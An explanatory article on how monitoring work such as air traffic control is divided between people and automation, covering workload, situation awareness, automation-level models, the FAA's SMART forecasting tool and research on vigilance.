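# Dividing work between people and AI in high-workload, safety-critical monitoring jobs

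## Monitoring jobs and how their work is divided

A monitoring job consists mainly of watching a live process and intervening before harm occurs. People who do this work include air traffic controllers, hospital staff who watch patients' vital signs, airport baggage screeners, nuclear control room operators and, more recently, remote supervisors of driverless vehicles. Machines have helped with these jobs for decades, mostly by gathering data and sounding alarms. AI systems can now attempt more central tasks, such as predicting what will happen and proposing a response. Employers and regulators therefore have to decide again which tasks people should do, which machines should do and which the two should share. This decision is called *task allocation* ("function allocation" in older writing), and research on it began in 1951 with a study of air traffic control.

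### A few minutes at a radar position

Controllers work in airport towers, in approach control rooms that handle the traffic around an airport, and in en route centres that handle aircraft between airports. Each sits at a *position*, a workstation with defined duties. An en route controller might look after one sector, a block of airspace with fixed boundaries, with nine aircraft on the radar screen. The controller looks over the screen (scanning). A tenth aircraft appears at the southern edge and its pilot calls in, and the controller matches the voice to a call sign, a radar symbol and a flight plan (identifying). The pilot wants to climb, but another airliner is crossing the aircraft's route at a higher level. The controller projects both paths forward and sees that in about five minutes the climb would bring the two aircraft too close together (predicting).

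Aircraft are "too close" when they lose *separation*, the minimum distance, sideways or vertical, that controllers must keep between them. On the basic course at NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control, the minimum is 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). A *conflict* is a loss of separation that is predicted to happen if nobody acts.

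The controller can resolve this conflict in at least two ways: stop the climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below the crossing one, or turn the crossing aircraft to pass behind so that the other can keep climbing (deciding). Trainees at NATS learn a fail-safe habit of trying to leave every aircraft on a path that would stay safe even if they never spoke to it again. The controller picks the lower level and gives the instruction by radio (instructing). The controller listens for mistakes as the pilot reads it back, then looks again a minute or so later to see that the aircraft has levelled off (checking compliance). Meanwhile, someone has to agree with the next sector where and at what level the aircraft will cross the boundary (coordinating).

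In practice, controllers don't always follow these steps in order. *Flight to the Future* (1997), an expert study of controllers' work by the US National Research Council, treats the steps as a loop. A controller who knows the answer from experience skips the planning, and what controllers already believe about the traffic affects where they look next. Expectations help with routine traffic because people readily perceive what they expect, but people are also prone to overlook what they don't expect, such as one wrong digit in a readback. Controllers can also forget the later check of the altitude, since they have to remember it while other aircraft are calling. They write notes on flight strips (paper slips, one per aircraft) partly as reminders.

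The other monitoring jobs have the same loop but run at different speeds. A baggage screener has seconds for each bag and may never see a real bomb in a career, but can stop the belt and look again. Reactor operators may go years without a serious emergency. If one comes, automatic systems shut the reactor down quickly, and the crew then has more time to diagnose the problem and keep the reactor cool. A hospital patient may decline over hours or collapse within a minute. Someone supervising driverless vehicles may have several to watch, but can often let a vehicle stop and wait. An aircraft in the air can't do that. As Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) pointed out in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, it has to keep flying and so has to keep going somewhere. Air traffic control also differs in which events are rare. Controllers deal with potential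 conflicts all day, but losses of separation are uncommon, largely because controllers prevent them.

### Offloading, replacement and supervision

*Offloading* means giving a machine a task that a person would otherwise do, while the person keeps the job. For example, a computer might take over the altitude check and sound a tone when an aircraft climbs past its assigned level, while the controller still predicts, decides and instructs. Replacement takes the person out of the job. In supervision, the machine controls the traffic, and the person watches the machine and steps in when it goes wrong. The definition of automation in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the design standard of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, covers all three because it requires only that a device now independently performs a function that a person used to perform.

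Fitts and his nine co-authors, psychologists advising the American government on future air traffic systems, drew much the same distinctions. They imagined four systems: a fully automatic one with no human operators; an automatic one with a human monitor; a semi-automatic one in which people perform certain critical functions; and one that people run themselves, with better displays, computers and communication links than they had in 1951. Offloading belongs to the last two, but a controller who gives up one task after another may become a supervisor without anyone having decided it.

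That result is the reverse of what Fitts and colleagues recommended, which was for machines to monitor people. They thought people were poor monitors of automatic machinery who tend to grow bored and inattentive over long quiet periods, a decline psychologists now call a vigilance decrement. Their example of a machine monitoring people was equipment that would make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, warned in its foreword that readers might dispute this view, and he wanted research to settle it.

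### Workload and the picture

Two concepts help in judging any division of tasks, because both describe the state in which it leaves the person.

*Workload* is the demand that tasks place on a person, relative to what that person can give. According to the National Research Council, events add more workload when they are frequent, complex, unexpected or unfamiliar. A wrong readback is simple to correct, and most of the effort goes into listening closely enough to catch it. When an aircraft breaks down on an active runway, the controller has to invent a solution on the spot. Workload also depends on who is working, because much of a controller's skill is local. An event that one controller handles by habit, in a sector worked for years, can demand hard thinking from an equally able colleague who is new there. The number of aircraft on the screen is therefore only a rough guide to workload.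 Controllers also manage their own workload when demand climbs too high, by changing methods, dropping low-priority tasks, or passing some to pilots and less busy colleagues.

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. These are the three levels in the standard definition, which comes from the engineer Mica Endsley. Air traffic controllers call situation awareness "the picture". In *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, Endsley and Rodgers (1994) worked out what each level contains for a controller, partly by interviewing eight experienced controllers who were then teaching at the FAA's academy.

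- **Level 1, perception.** The controller has taken in the facts: call signs, positions, altitudes, speeds, weather, requests from pilots.
- **Level 2, comprehension.** The controller grasps what the facts mean together, for instance how much separation two aircraft have now, or how far one has strayed from its clearance.
- **Level 3, projection.** The controller knows where things are heading: that the climbing aircraft and the crossing one will conflict, and which airspace will be free for a way round.

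A novice may match an expert at the first level of situation awareness, perceiving information, but fall short at the second, understanding what it means. Endsley and Rodgers also distinguish awareness from decision-making. Even an excellent controller can make a bad decision if he or she misunderstands the situation, while a beginner may know exactly what is happening but not what to do about it.

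A controller's mental picture of the traffic takes time to build and can have gaps. Endsley and Rodgers cite a near-collision between two wide-body jets, a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller had seen that the two might conflict, but became absorbed in secondary tasks, stopped following the situation and did not mention it to the colleague who took over the position. One of the pilots avoided the collision at the last minute with a manoeuvre that injured 24 people. For this reason, controllers use a checklist briefing at every change of shift. The same difficulty arises when a person takes over from a machine. Fitts and colleagues recognised in 1951 that nobody can decide well in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and shortly before.

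### The Fitts list and what it leaves out

The best-known part of the 1951 report is a comparison of what people and machines do better, now usually called the Fitts list.

| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
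| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning (from many cases to a general principle) | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list implies that each task should go to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. The machine would work out whether two aircraft on known headings will pass within 5 miles of each other, since this is deduction. Handling an emergency unlike any earlier one takes judgement, so the controller would keep that task.

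Fitts and his co-authors compared people only with "present-day machines" and said that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Some entries are now out of date. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) points to machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning and to computers that beat people at recognising faces under certain conditions. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list at all. Yet designers still start from it. *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation* (CORDIS) traces the roots of the European Union's SafeTeam project on digital assistants for pilots and controllers, launched in 2022, to the 1951 work.

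The main objection to such a list is that it compares people and machines task by task, a problem that revising outdated entries would not fix. In 2002, the human factors researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected what an earlier paper had named the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one task and leave everything else as it was. They argued, roughly, that the tasks in a job depend on one another, and that a person's skill at one depends partly on doing the others. So when a machine takes over a task, the person's performance on the remaining tasks may change, and the comparison that justified the move no longer describes the resulting job.

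When the controller checked altitudes, every look at the screen also refreshed their mental picture of the traffic and might catch an unrelated aircraft drifting off course. A computer that checks altitudes makes those looks unnecessary. It also creates new tasks, such as judging whether a warning tone is genuine and noticing when the tool has stopped working. The computer may well be better than any person at the check itself, but the list cannot be used to determine whether controller and computer together are better at keeping aircraft apart.

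De Winter and Dodou still defend the Fitts list. They read it as a theory that explains which functions designers automate, and they argue that its critics, who want people and machines to work as complementary partners, give no definite answer on whether to automate a particular function. Their criticism is fair, since an engineer has to assign the altitude check to someone or something. But a theory of what designers usually do doesn't show that they chose well. De Winter and Dodou also note that the 1951 report itself discussed lost skills and the difficulty of taking over from a failed machine, and that the list models neither. The Fitts approach is still a sensible way to pick functions that might be automated, but justifying the choice requires comparing the whole job before the change with the whole job after it.

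### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a more detailed way to describe automation. They accepted that automation changes what people do and doesn't just replace it. They split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. A machine can do much of the work at one stage and none at another, so designers need to describe the level of automation separately for each stage.

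In the controller's few minutes of work, scanning and identifying are acquisition, predicting is analysis, and deciding is its own stage. Giving instructions and passing an agreed level to the next sector are both action. Checking compliance starts the cycle again, because the controller has new information to acquire and analyse.

Within each stage, the degree of automation can vary. The scale for decisions has ten steps. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. At successively higher steps, it lists the options, recommends one, carries out its recommendation if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time. At the highest, it decides and acts without regard to the person. The European aviation regulator similarly classifies AI systems by increasing autonomy.

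Many controllers today have a conflict detection tool that takes in radar positions and flight plans without help, so acquisition is highly automated. Analysis is also highly automated, because the tool projects each flight path forward and marks the pairs of aircraft that may lose separation. Decision and action are fully manual, because the tool recommends nothing and sends nothing to the aircraft. In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues described this as the general state of the field, with tools that flagged conflicts and predicted paths but no system in operation that automated the controller's decisions. An experimental assistant for remotely run airport towers, described in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), is high on the automation scale for both decision and action, because it carries out repetitive tasks and can take certain actions unless the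 controller vetoes them.

The model also provides a test for a proposed design. Under Parasuraman and colleagues' procedure, the designer first asks how a given profile affects the person's workload, situation awareness and skills, and whether it invites complacency. The designer then asks how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. The procedure therefore already allows for the objection Dekker and Woods raised two years later. In practice, however, the stages are less distinct than in the model. A tool that marks three pairs of aircraft out of forty is classed as performing only analysis, but it also largely determines which pairs the controller will think about.

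### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a person or tool decides whether to flag a case, two outcomes are correct and two are errors. A *hit* is an alert when there is danger, a *miss* is no alert when there is danger, and a *false alarm* is an alert when there is no danger. The fourth outcome, no alert when there is no danger, accounts for most of an ordinary day. Setting a tool to react to weaker signs increases both hits and false alarms.

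The probability that an alert is real also depends on the *base rate*, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft and that 10 of them would lose separation if nobody acted. The base rate is 1 in 1,000. The tool catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly marks 1 in every 100 harmless pairs, which makes about 100 false alarms. The controller gets about 109 alerts, and only about one in twelve is real. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs were true conflicts instead, the same tool, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, would produce 900 hits and 90 false alarms, and ten out of eleven alerts would be real.

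A colleague can check a suspicious bag by opening it, but scoring an air traffic control alert as a hit or a false alarm takes more care. If the controller responds to the alert by turning one of the aircraft, no loss of separation follows, and nobody can observe directly whether the alert was correct. An analyst has to reconstruct where the two aircraft would have gone without the turn.

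## Which information-processing tasks can be handed over

Machines already do much of the information processing in monitoring jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described four stages of this processing: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The early stages are generally easier to hand over than the late ones, but the person gives up something even at the first stage.

### Gathering and recording information

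Alaska Airlines runs about 1,500 flights on a typical day, and dispatchers in an office near Seattle guide most of them. Each dispatcher watches as many as five screens of traffic, weather and wind data. Since 2021 they have also had Flyways AI, a tool from a small company, Air Space Intelligence, that merges the feeds into one picture and suggests routes, though the dispatcher still chooses which to use. The airline credits Flyways with saving tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year, according to *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026).

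Computers are well suited to merging feeds because they can reread every source many times a minute and put them all on the same map and clock. But the dispatcher may lose track of where each fact came from. Someone who compares a weather screen with a traffic screen can notice that the two disagree, or that one of them hasn't changed for ten minutes. Merging software resolves such discrepancies before anyone sees them, and stale data look the same as fresh data unless the designer marks their age.

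Record-keeping is also moving to computers, as electronic flight strips replace the controller's paper slips. The tower at Reagan National Airport in Washington had switched by February 2026, according to the FAA's *DRIVING THE NEWS* (2026), and Government Executive (2026) reported a national total of 17 towers that April. Electronic strips don't need AI, but they make other tools possible. A program that checks altitudes can read the entries, which it could not do with handwritten slips, and colleagues at other positions can see each entry as soon as the controller makes it.

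Paper strips also serve as reminders. Writing down the assigned altitude helps the controller remember it, and this benefit is lost if the computer fills it in. To keep it, a designer can have the controller enter the altitude and the computer copy it everywhere else, though this saves less effort than having the computer do both.

Speech recognition could take over more of the typing. The software turns radio speech into text, picks out the call sign, the type of instruction and the number, such as an altitude, and fills in the flight strip. Radio noise, fast talkers and similar call signs make this harder than dictation in a quiet office. Errors are also more serious, because a wrong altitude on a strip may mislead everyone who reads it and cause errors in other software that uses it.

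### Checking readbacks

Once the software has the text, it can begin the second stage, analysis. For example, if a controller clears an aircraft down to 8,000 feet and the pilot reads back 6,000, the program compares the two numbers and raises an alert. The task seems ideal for a machine because it is repetitive, it has a right answer, and people are unreliable at it because they tend to hear what they expect.

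Like human listeners, many speech recognisers rely on expectation, resolving an unclear sound by choosing the likelier phrase. If the designer gives the recogniser the altitude that the controller has just assigned, it may interpret a noisy "six" as the expected "eight" and repeat the mistake it was meant to catch.

The other difficulty is that wrong readbacks are rare, so false alarms can outnumber real ones even when the program is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots make 5 wrong readbacks in every 1,000. The program catches 4 of them, but it also transcribes 2 per cent of the 995 correct ones wrongly, which produces about 20 false alarms. Only one alert in six is real. If the program transcribed only 0.2 per cent wrongly, there would be about 2 false alarms, and two alerts in three would be real. A recogniser that gets 98 per cent of numbers right is therefore good enough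 to draft a strip that somebody will check, but probably not good enough to interrupt a busy controller.

A controller loses little by having a program listen to readbacks, as long as the controller keeps listening too, since the readback takes the same few seconds either way. A controller who leaves the listening to the program will miss the hesitation in a pilot's voice. This kind of over-reliance comes up again when a person and a machine check the same thing.

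### SMART

Analysis also includes prediction. Tools that predict whether two aircraft will come too close raise geometric questions that need separate treatment. The FAA handed a large part of another task, forecasting how much traffic will arrive in a region, to AI in the autumn of 2026.

The system is called SMART, for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. In June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence, the maker of Flyways, a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. The contract covers two linked products, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. Flow Management Data and Services will replace the FAA's ageing software for managing traffic flows, and SMART will be an add-on to the new software.

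SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts where congestion will develop hours, days or weeks ahead, and recommends changes to routes and schedules. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

The FAA began limited operations of SMART on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports, and extended it to all 22 of the country's en route centres on 10 November. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to local facilities, where managers decide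 whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

In November the FAA said that 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, and that each had on average flown 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 fewer gallons of fuel. Over 50 days, that comes to three or four flights a day and a total saving of 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes, according to an FAA example reported by Scripps News.

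These are the only results the FAA has offered, and they are hard to interpret. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) pointed out that the agency did not explain how it calculated the savings or what period it compared them with. The FAA also did not say what share of recommendations local facilities accepted. A shorter route for one flight may delay others, so an average over the rerouted flights alone can't show whether traffic as a whole moved faster. The FAA has published no comparison between SMART's forecasts and those of the software and specialists it already had.

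At a House hearing on 1 December, Representative Hank Johnson asked for the benchmarks that would show whether SMART had been ready to expand. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, named none, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. Bedford said the agency had assigned a safety officer to the project and had expanded SMART because others in aviation wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. He also said SMART's predictions could have helped planners find a way round a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. That is a reasonable hope, but the FAA could test it by running SMART on the data from that day and a hundred other stormy days, and counting how often its predictions would have helped.

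### The objections to SMART

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, so it could not say how the tool would affect controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*.

On 9 October, more than two dozen House members asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency answered questions about safety testing, training and oversight. They wanted to know how the tool would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage, and who would be responsible if one of its recommendations contributed to an accident. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that they had heard some frontline staff learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government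 Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate, partly because they worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information".

A third letter followed on 24 November. Its 24 signatories objected that the FAA had expanded SMART nationwide only 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. They also cited reports that the agency had retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, and mentioned a telecommunications failure on 13 November that stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor to that failure because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

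The outage is weak evidence against SMART if the FAA's explanation is right. The fear of hallucination seems to come from chatbots, but Davis writes in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI. SMART's forecasts can still be wrong.

The complaint about staff is harder to dismiss. The FAA's main assurance is that people review every recommendation, but they can do this well only if they have learned where the tool tends to go wrong. Officials say they trained employees and tested the system in phases before the expansion. They haven't shown how well managers review the recommendations, and the acceptance rate alone wouldn't show it. Managers might accept 98 per cent of recommendations because nearly all are good, or because they have stopped checking. To find out which, the FAA would have to slip some bad recommendations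 into an exercise and see how many the managers reject.

### Planning traffic and keeping aircraft apart

Bedford's other assurance is that SMART runs separately from the systems that controllers use. How reassuring this is depends on how much SMART's task differs from the controllers', and the terminology makes that harder to judge. *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, an FAA fact sheet, says the tool will identify "potential conflicts", but these are mostly clashes between schedules, weather and capacity, not conflicts in the controller's sense.

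A planner checks whether too many aircraft are due in one place. Suppose a sector can take 15 aircraft at a time and the noon forecast is for 19 at four o'clock. The planner can hold four of them on the ground or reroute them, without needing to know which aircraft would have passed close to each other. The plan still helps if the true number turns out to be 18 or 20. At four o'clock, the controller has to know each aircraft's position and height, and has a few minutes to act. The controller's mistakes can kill people, while the planner's usually waste time and fuel, and the planner can often undo them while the aircraft is still at the gate.

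So a forecasting tool may be good enough for planning but nowhere near good enough for separation. Planning errors still affect controllers, because planners limit the traffic in a sector to what its controllers can handle. If the forecast is for 14 aircraft and 19 arrive, the controllers have to manage the extra five. Reroutes also add to controllers' workload by bringing unfamiliar traffic into their sectors. The lawmakers' question about outages was therefore fair, since a tool can reduce safety even if it isn't meant to improve it.

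The tasks also come close together in time. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that SMART is for traffic managers, who oversee the airspace as a whole, and does not automate air traffic control. But NBC Palm Springs' *FAA Begins Rolling Out AI Tool to Help Manage Air Traffic* (2026) gives an example in which a controller has one aircraft speed up slightly and another slow down to space their arrivals better. Those aircraft are already in flight. If SMART does make suggestions at that stage, someone who is also keeping aircraft apart will have to carry them out.

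### Recommending a course and carrying it out

Recommending a reroute belongs to the third stage, decision. The machine's strength here is that it can score many options, while no dispatcher could work through the routes of every flight in the country by hand. Buckendorf compares SMART to a chess aid that looks four or five moves ahead.

However, the ranking depends on what the designer set the program to optimise. For example, one route round a line of storms might save 10 minutes but carry a one-in-ten chance of a diversion that adds 60, for an average saving of 4 minutes. Another might save 2 minutes for certain. A program that minimises average delay will rank the first route higher, but a manager who knows that the diversion airport has no room for more aircraft tonight will prefer the second. A manager who doesn't think to check for the diversion risk won't learn of it from the ranking.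 People who get their options from a list may also lose practice at thinking of options that aren't on it.

SMART has no part in the fourth stage, action, but other machines do. Infusion pumps deliver drugs to hospital patients at a set rate, and computers can set the routes for trains in railway signalling. Machines are fast and consistent at this, and the evidence from complex work is encouraging. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports a signalling experiment in which people's perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, in both normal and disrupted running. Performance also varied least from person to person at the highest level. A middle level provided much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost.

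When a machine acts, the person loses a last chance to reconsider and a natural way of knowing what has happened. A controller who speaks an instruction knows that it went out, but one whose computer sends it has to check. The controller also has to know what to do if the computer stops sending instructions. Balfe's disrupted phases didn't test this, because the trouble was on the railway rather than in the automation.

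### Where the cost of failure begins

Experiments have directly tested what happens when automation fails. The best-known summary of their results is a 2014 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch, which pooled 18 experiments from several fields. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the degrees within each experiment, giving manual work a rank of zero. A later stage, or a higher level within a stage, counted as more automation.

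They then used Kendall's tau to calculate how closely each outcome followed that ranking. Tau runs from −1 (the outcome always falls as automation rises) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (it always rises). Not every experiment measured every outcome. The averages were as follows.

| Outcome as automation increased | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while the automation worked | +0.51 |
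| Performance on other tasks at the same time | +0.29 |
| Performance on the automated task after the automation failed and the person took over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |

All but the last were statistically significant. More automation was thus associated with better performance in routine conditions and worse performance after the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

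This result suggests that a designer can automate the first two stages heavily with little downside but should be more careful with the third. However, tau measures how consistently an outcome moves in one direction, not how far it moves. An average of −0.34 therefore doesn't show whether people who take over from a failed machine are a little slower or lose control altogether.

The size of the loss matters because a designer has to weigh frequent small gains against a rare failure. If a planning tool saves 30 minutes of delay a day and fails one day in 1,000, it saves about 500 hours of delay between failures. It is therefore worth using unless a failure does more harm than 500 hours of delay. Automation may well be worthwhile for a tool like SMART, whose failures should mostly cause delay. For a tool that chooses the controller's instructions, the designer also has to account for the risk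 of a collision.

### The challenge from the control room

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect holds in complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automated support from a computerised procedure system. At one point a valve failed to close.

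Higher degrees of automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with the failed valve, and the crews' situation awareness improved on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". In an earlier exchange, they had argued more generally that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers can't predict performance in a control room from results on simple tasks.

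The lumberjack model's supporters replied in 2020. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, conceded that the meta-analysis had included too few studies of real operators in real settings. They did not accept that the simulator study had filled the gap, and gave five reasons:

- What failed was a valve in the plant. The procedure system went on working, and a working aid might well help a crew to handle a broken valve.
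- The awareness measure asked operators which plant readings were important. It did not ask what those readings were at the time, so an operator could score well without knowing whether the valve was open or closed.
- The operators' own ratings did show the predicted pattern, with more trouble staying in touch with the process at higher degrees of automation.
- Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a real difference.
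- The study had no measure of routine performance, which is half of the trade-off.

The first reason is the strongest. In air traffic terms, the simulator study resembles an engine failure on an aircraft while the controller's tools work normally, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the tools. The study still has practical value, because crews also face broken valves and automation didn't hurt them there, but it does little to change the 2014 finding about failed automation. The argument that complex systems differ in kind also limits the study's relevance to air traffic control. If results don't carry over from a laboratory to a control room, they may not carry over from a reactor to an en route centre either. Wickens and colleagues called the question open, and it remains so. Designers have a plausible warning, but how widely it applies will remain uncertain until someone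 switches off a decision aid while a good number of working controllers are using it and measures the effect.

All 18 experiments also predate today's AI. Recent work has begun to look at how people choose who gets a task. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to play a manager who gives each project to either a human worker or an AI system. The participants knew how accurate each was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the work. In the first experiment, with 200 of the participants, it took about 35 points of enjoyment to outweigh a 10-point difference in accuracy. In the second, where the researchers labelled each project by its stakes, the figure rose from about 30 points at low stakes to 61 at high stakes.

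People therefore gave accuracy more weight when more depended on the result, but they never ignored the worker. The choices were hypothetical and none involved a monitoring job, so the numbers don't transfer to a control room. The underlying concern still applies there. Collins and colleagues note that AI may take over tasks that people enjoy and leave them to check its output, which they may like much less. A designer who hands over each task on accuracy alone can easily create such a job.

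### Where informing ends and deciding begins

If a tool's failures have worse consequences once it starts to help choose an action, designers need to know when it is doing so. This is hard to tell for two kinds of tool.

A display that filters out data can affect a controller's decision without recommending anything, even though the four-stage model places filtering in acquisition, well within the stages treated as safe to automate. Suppose a program removes from the radar screen every aircraft it rates as irrelevant to the controller's next decision, and it wrongly rates 10 out of 1,000 relevant aircraft as irrelevant. If the program only dimmed those 10, and the controller would notice 8 of them anyway, 2 would go unseen. If it removes them, all 10 go unseen and play no part in what the controller decides.

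Every display leaves things out. Controllers can already hide aircraft that are far above or below their sector, and this isn't regarded as letting the screen make their decisions. That filter follows a fixed rule, so a controller who knows the rule knows what is missing. But a program that has learned from past traffic what counts as relevant may follow no rule that anyone can state. Such a filter informs the controller, rather than deciding for them, only if the controller can see that it has hidden something and can get it back in time to use it. The same is true of a summary. A local manager who receives a suggestion from SMART without the data behind it can accept or reject it, but has little basis for choosing.

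The other hard case is a single recommendation under time pressure. Suppose a tool proposes turning an aircraft 20 degrees to the right, and the controller needs 40 seconds to check the turn against the surrounding traffic. If the proposal comes ten minutes ahead, the controller can check it, look for something better and refuse it. If it comes with 30 seconds to go, the controller can only accept it unchecked or refuse it without an alternative. Parasuraman and colleagues' scale puts both situations at the same level because the computer recommends and the person decides, although in the second situation the computer has in effect made the decision.

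SMART's planning recommendations mostly pass this test, since a manager with hours to decide has time to check them. The speed adjustments for arriving aircraft would leave much less time. Whether the person still counts as the one who decides in such a case is partly a question about responsibility, but the designer can help with the timing. The tool can make its proposal earlier. It can also give a reason that the controller can verify at a glance, such as "passes 7 miles behind", which might cut the check from 40 seconds to 10. Offering a second option gives the controller a real choice but lengthens the check, so it helps only when there is time to spare.

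When people don't have time to make a decision themselves, it may be better to openly let the machine make it. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is seconds away, and pilots train to follow it at once. Its designers had to show that it was reliable enough to obey. A tool that gives controllers 30 seconds to answer should have to meet the same standard, even if its maker calls it advisory.

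## Vigilance and automatic alerts

An airliner's collision system may check for nearby aircraft for thousands of hours before it has to issue an instruction to climb. This kind of monitoring seems an obvious task for a machine, and Fitts and colleagues recommended automating it in 1951. Whether automation helps depends on how badly people keep watch, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s, and on how people respond to the machine's alerts.

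### What counts as vigilance

*Vigilance* is staying ready to notice a rare signal over a long period. Alertness is a more general readiness to respond to anything that happens. A vigilant person is watching for something in particular, which is how Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) distinguish vigilance from alertness in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. A controller can be wide awake and quick on the radio and still fail to watch one aircraft's altitude. Vigilance also involves long stretches with little to react to, as on an empty motorway but not in rush-hour city traffic, where a driver is always busy.

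Fatigue is a state of reduced capacity that can come from lost sleep, long hours or hard work. It makes vigilance worse, but rested people also miss more signals, or respond to them more slowly, as a watch goes on. This decline is called the *vigilance decrement*. Someone who consistently misses a third of signals throughout a watch performs poorly but shows no decrement.

Searching a single image differs from a vigilance task because the image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. Vigilance experiments use brief signals, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, so a person who looks away at the wrong moment can miss one entirely. Still, a baggage screener's whole shift is somewhat like a radar watch, since hundreds of searches go by without a bomb.

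### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators on patrol aircraft were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their task and published the results in 1948. Participants watched a 6-inch pointer move round a plain white face, one step every second, and had to report when it jumped two steps. This happened about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, or roughly once in every 150 movements.

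In Mackworth's clock test, detection fell by about 10 per cent after the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes variations on the test. Participants who had a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered fully. Others, who had to listen for a telephone while they watched, did worse overall but improved sharply when a call after an hour encouraged them to try harder. People who were missing the pointer's double jumps could evidently still see them.

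Later experiments suggest that the clock test may overstate the problem. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies in which people watched for simple visual signals. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, detection declined only slightly, and nearly all of the decline occurred within about 35 minutes. The decline was greater for moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, perhaps because following them also tires the eyes. Teichner complained that most researchers gave participants little practice and did not properly measure how well they could detect the signal before the watch began.

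An FAA experiment in the late 1970s resembled air traffic control more closely. Fifty-two people spent two hours monitoring a simulated radar display of the kind designers expected in a highly automated future. The display always showed 16 targets, and 10 times in each half-hour the letters and numbers on one of them changed in a particular way. People took significantly longer to notice the change as the session went on.

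### Failing to see and failing to report

A person may miss a signal because it has become harder to tell from the background (a loss of *sensitivity*) or because he or she now wants more evidence before reporting one (a stricter *criterion*). These terms come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such decisions. If hits and false alarms both fall, the criterion has probably become stricter, but if only hits fall, the person has lost sensitivity.

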